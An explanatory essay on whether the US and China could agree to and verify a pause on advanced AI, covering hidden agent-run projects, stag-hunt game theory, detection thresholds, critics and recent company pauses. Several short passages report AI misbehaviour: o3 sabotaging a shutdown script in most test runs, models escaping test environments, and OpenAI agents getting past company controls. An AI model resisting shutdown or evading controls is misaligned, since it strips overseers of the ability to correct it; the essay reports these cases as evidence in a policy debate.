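AI agents are easy to copy, and they don't resign or defect. Scher expects that once agents are good enough, a secret project will need only compute. The treaty would then have to control how people run AI systems as well as how they train them, which is harder because running a model takes relatively few chips. Inspectors could check the work of agents at declared data centres, but this would give real confidence only if inspectors had found almost all the other data centres.

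A hidden project that uses agents would still be short of chips. Human researchers can think without a data centre, but agents use compute that the project also needs for its experiments. A small hidden cluster could run far fewer agents than companies with millions of chips could if the rules let them. If compute is the main constraint on progress, as Plan A assumes, replacing people with agents removes the need for willing staff but leaves the project slow. Agents would help the project much more if the main constraint is good ideas.

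A hidden project also has to obtain a capable agent. Companies can keep their best models on their own servers and refuse requests to do forbidden research, although Scher doubts that their security would withstand a determined state. He also suggests preventing developers from training such agents, for example by limiting computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data. That would rule out many coding tools that companies now sell. It would also have to happen before capable agents spread, since a later rule would not affect copies that a hidden project already had.

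## Would rival governments agree to an AI pause and keep it?

Inspectors can check data centres only if governments let them in, so a pause on advanced AI depends on whether rival governments want one. The United States and China matter most. Each has to judge what it would gain by racing, what it would lose if the other raced alone, and how far it can trust the other's promises.

### Two games

Sceptics of an AI treaty usually assume that rival governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whether or not the other pauses, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused.

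If an AI pause is a stag hunt, each government prefers a mutual halt to any other outcome. The name comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can run off after a passing hare, and then the others catch nothing. A hunter will stay if he trusts the rest to stay, because a share of a deer is worth more than a hare, but he will leave if he expects them to leave.

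Rival governments can end up racing to build AI whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each government races only because it fears the other will, so proof that the other had stopped would be enough to stop it. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would keep racing despite that proof unless it expected a penalty for racing or a reward for halting.

### What governments believe about AI

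The game depends partly on how likely a government thinks the builder of superintelligence is to lose control of it. Suppose a government values being the only one with superintelligence at 10, a mutual halt at 4, and a rival's victory at −10. If both sides race, each is equally likely to win. If the winner loses control of its system, everyone suffers a catastrophe that the government values at −50. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the government at two levels of that risk.

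| Outcome | 5 percent risk | 20 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 7 | −2 |
| Both race | −2.5 | −10 |
| It halts alone | −12 | −18 |

If the risk is 5 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, the government would rather halt if its rival halts, but it would still race if its rival raced, because halting alone would give up any chance of winning without removing the danger. That makes the game a stag hunt, and with these values the change happens once the risk passes 10 percent.

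Even if it puts the risk at 20 percent, the government should halt only if it thinks its rival is more than about 57 percent likely to do the same. Good inspections could give it that confidence. Both governments also have to be worried about the risk because, as in the unilateralist's curse, the more optimistic one determines what both do. If one puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20, the first will race regardless and the second will race because the first does.

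In a 2025 talk, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argued that a superintelligence its builders had failed to align would kill them along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner a real advantage. A government that agreed with him would see little to win by racing. President Trump has described the prize very differently. After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI.)

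Dario Amodei of Anthropic is somewhere between the two. He wants to slow AI down, but he thinks companies can build it safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He therefore calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, is more pessimistic about safety. Replying for the project in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

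A government may also doubt that superintelligence is near. To that government, AI is like any other valuable technology, and a pause would mean giving up money and military strength for no obvious benefit.

### When cheating pays

The threat of a penalty can hold a deal together even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let *d* be the chance that others detect a secret project in time, *G* the gain if the project escapes detection, and *L* the loss if they catch it. Cheating pays when

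(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*

If the gain from undetected cheating (*G*) is 10 and the loss from being caught (*L*) is 20, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below one third. At a 25 percent chance, the expected gain is 7.5 and the expected loss is 5. At 50 percent, the expected gain is 5 and the expected loss is 10, so inspectors who missed half of all secret projects would still deter a government that compared the two.

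The penalty can be as simple as a return to racing. In the table above, at a risk of 5 percent, a government that cheats undetected gets 7 instead of 4, a gain of 3. If its rival catches it and goes back to racing, it gets −2.5 instead of 4, a loss of 6.5. A chance of detection above 32 percent would then be enough to deter cheating, even without sanctions.

A belief that the winner will get a permanent, decisive lead undoes this. In general, detection has to exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*) to deter. With *L* still at 20, the requirement rises quickly as the prize grows:

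| Gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33 percent |
| 100 | 83 percent |
| 1,000 | 98 percent |

The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material, even when governments have already declared that material. Nobody could promise a 98 percent chance of detecting hidden data centres. Inspections alone are unlikely to deter leaders who believe that superintelligence will let its owner dominate everyone else permanently and that they can control it.

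But *G* should include the chance that the secret project succeeds. Plan A describes a hypothetical hidden Chinese project with half a percent of the compute that had been going into AI research. If Chinese leaders thought such a project had a 5 percent chance of reaching superintelligence before the deal ended, a prize of 1,000 would have an expected value of only 50, and a chance of detection above 71 percent would deter them. At a 1 percent chance of success, the detection threshold falls back to 33 percent. Keeping hidden projects small therefore slows them and also makes them less tempting.

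Detection also has to lead to punishment. If other governments act on only half the violations they find, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gains, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating doubles from one third to two thirds. Past responses to weapons programmes are not encouraging. The United States tolerated Pakistan's bomb programme for most of a decade because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took until 2021 to suspend Syria's vote.

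The penalties under discussion for an AI treaty range from sanctions to destroying a violator's data centres, according to the summary of Scher's talk. Sanctions are a weaker threat against China than they look, because the United States already refuses to sell it the best chips and so can't threaten to withdraw them. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy is the H200, a second-tier model that requires a licence, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the limits further, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States could offer to sell China some of the best chips in return for compliance, perhaps for use only in monitored data centres, and could then threaten to stop those sales if China broke the treaty.

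### The case against a treaty

The most thorough case that China would sign an AI treaty and cheat is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it. The Chinese Communist Party controls China's courts, they argue, so it could sign and then make sure nobody in China complied. They also argue that China wants controls because it is behind, and that its best strategy is to slow everyone else while it speeds up.

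They see the same pattern in history. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, and the other powers knew but did nothing. The Soviet Union had a poor record of compliance during the Cold War. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, software and talent, and develop AI as fast as possible.

The legal difference is real, and it also affects whether insiders report violations. An American engineer who reported a secret project could turn to courts and newspapers, while the Soviet case suggests that very few people in a police state ever report one. But treaty advocates propose to rely on foreign inspectors at the data centres rather than on Chinese courts, with challenge inspections where they suspect there are other data centres.

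China is behind in AI, but that doesn't show it would cheat on a pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei puts the leading American companies at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That gap would stay roughly the same if both countries paused, but China could close it within a year if only the United States did. Washington would therefore need to know quickly whether China was complying. If China were caught cheating, it would risk a renewed race against a rival with more and better chips.

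Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. This is a good argument against a treaty that permits some uses of a model and forbids others. It is much weaker against a limit on training new models, because training takes large numbers of chips. Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing time can't be inspected or capped. But they also call for controls on hardware, cloud access and even chips already in circulation, all of which would require governments to track chips without China's help.

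Their evidence that current controls leak therefore counts against both policies. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If chips can't be traced, denial will fail as surely as a treaty. (A note at the end discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains these arguments, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of the authors. That doesn't make them wrong.)

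Scher concedes that small data centres would be hard to find and that a ban on research would be hard to verify, so the two sides agree on more of the technical problem than their conclusions suggest. They disagree mainly about how much undetected cheating would be dangerous.

Dodge and Hochberg also report an experiment that fits poorly with their advice to hurry. In May 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested whether models would let a script shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a sign that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. If American and Chinese leaders drew the same lesson, they would raise their estimates of the risk of losing control, which would make it more likely that the two countries are in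 a stag hunt.

The Washington Free Beacon objects instead that a pause comes too late. Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model to attack Taiwanese government websites, and it argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while others are attacking. But a halt in training more powerful models wouldn't require anyone to give up existing ones, and attackers would stop getting better ones. A halt would hurt defenders if they needed the next generation of models to repair weaknesses that today's models can already exploit. That is possible, which is a reason to time a pause carefully.

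Other critics think the nuclear comparison makes an AI treaty look easier than it would be. A Russian-language essay on the Azerbaijani news site Minval argues that the nuclear order looks better in hindsight than it was, since the world came within one or two decisions of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. It says AI would be harder to control because private companies build it for profit and its components are harder to count. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and that computing power is only the closest substitute.

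These points are mostly right, and advocates concede several of them. Scher himself says that precedents show only that such agreements are possible, and that AI is more useful in peacetime and less widely feared than nuclear weapons. He also compares an AI treaty with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer. Annual sales of those gases were about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion at the time of his talk. These figures measure different things, but the gap gives some idea of how much larger the financial interests opposed to an AI treaty would be.

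The Minval essay also observes that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to make governments act on their fears. The recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments alarmed Washington, but they did no great damage and most people never noticed them. Disasters help to produce treaties but aren't always necessary, since governments agreed to ban biological weapons without one. But the American military had little use for those weapons, whereas it considers AI useful.

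### Companies that paused anyway

Companies face a smaller version of the same choice. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it dropped this promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. It seems to have expected that its rivals would keep going and that pausing alone would achieve little.

Yet both leading companies then paused some work without any agreement. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in the summer, and suspended more in September after its AI agents had got past its controls. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, says that the September pause hurt the company's competitive position and that the company paused without knowing what standards its rivals were following. OpenAI was like a hunter who stays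 at his post without being able to see the others. The pause did not last long. By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, calls the latest frontier model.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports.

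Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much delay these steps would cause. The six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The longer wait that Amodei recommends would delay it by about two months. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog. He likened the new commitments to slowing to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

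No one outside Anthropic can check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, notes that the company's own documents are the only source for the original and new dates. Anthropic told investors about the delay in October, before its shares went on sale, and described it as a way to protect the model from theft. It released two new models in November, ten days before the listing. Google didn't slow down either, releasing four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

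These pauses show that a company in a race will sometimes stop for a few weeks without a promise from its rivals, which the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma would not predict. They are weak evidence that companies would stop for years, because a short delay that also prevents theft or an embarrassing accident may be worth it for purely commercial reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei says only a law can ensure wide compliance. A law can take competitors out of a prisoner's dilemma by punishing any of them that race, but no authority can impose such a law on the United States and China.

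Many employees of AI companies would accept a slower pace. In 2026, more than 1,100 of them (the Washington Free Beacon says thousands) signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". If all 1,100 were among the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the leading companies, they would make up about a fifth of that staff, though some may have had other jobs. Signing such a letter is much easier than refusing to work or reporting an employer. Still, a company that planned to cheat on a pause would have to hire from a workforce in which many people had publicly asked for ways to slow development. Chinese researchers' views are harder to know because signing such a letter would be riskier for them.

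### Washington, Moscow and Beijing

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits.

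When the treaty ended, inspectors still knew how to count warheads, but the relationship between the two governments had failed. Better inspection technology would not have repaired it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an essay for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2026) warns of a more dangerous era unless governments agree on new restraints, since the United States, Russia and China are all trying to upgrade their arsenals.

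But the treaty was in force for 15 years, four more than Plan A's deal would need, and it survived three changes of American president. Joe Biden extended it two days before it would have lapsed in 2021. An AI deal from 2029 to 2040 would also have to outlast the American elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 20 percent chance of producing a president who abandoned the deal, the deal would have a 64 percent chance of surviving both. Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement suggests this risk is not small.

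The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about halting it. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such a channel could help if, for example, AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid and the first country's government had to convince the second's that this wasn't an attack. The channel was still not working in mid-November, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)).

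Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement after the talks mentioned the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

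Both sides probably give up little by making the promise, since few generals want to hand major decisions to a machine. They would give up far more by halting development, and Trump has rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead". Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. Chan also calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

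Some members of Congress want the United States to act first. A bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders intends to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*. The bill has little chance of becoming law soon with Trump in the White House.

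Lifland also wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China turned out to be determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Pausing first would only help the rival in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it could persuade the rival to stop too. A country with a lead of six to twelve months could wait three months for an answer and still be ahead. But China would need to verify that American companies had stopped, and nobody outside Anthropic can verify the pause it announced in November.
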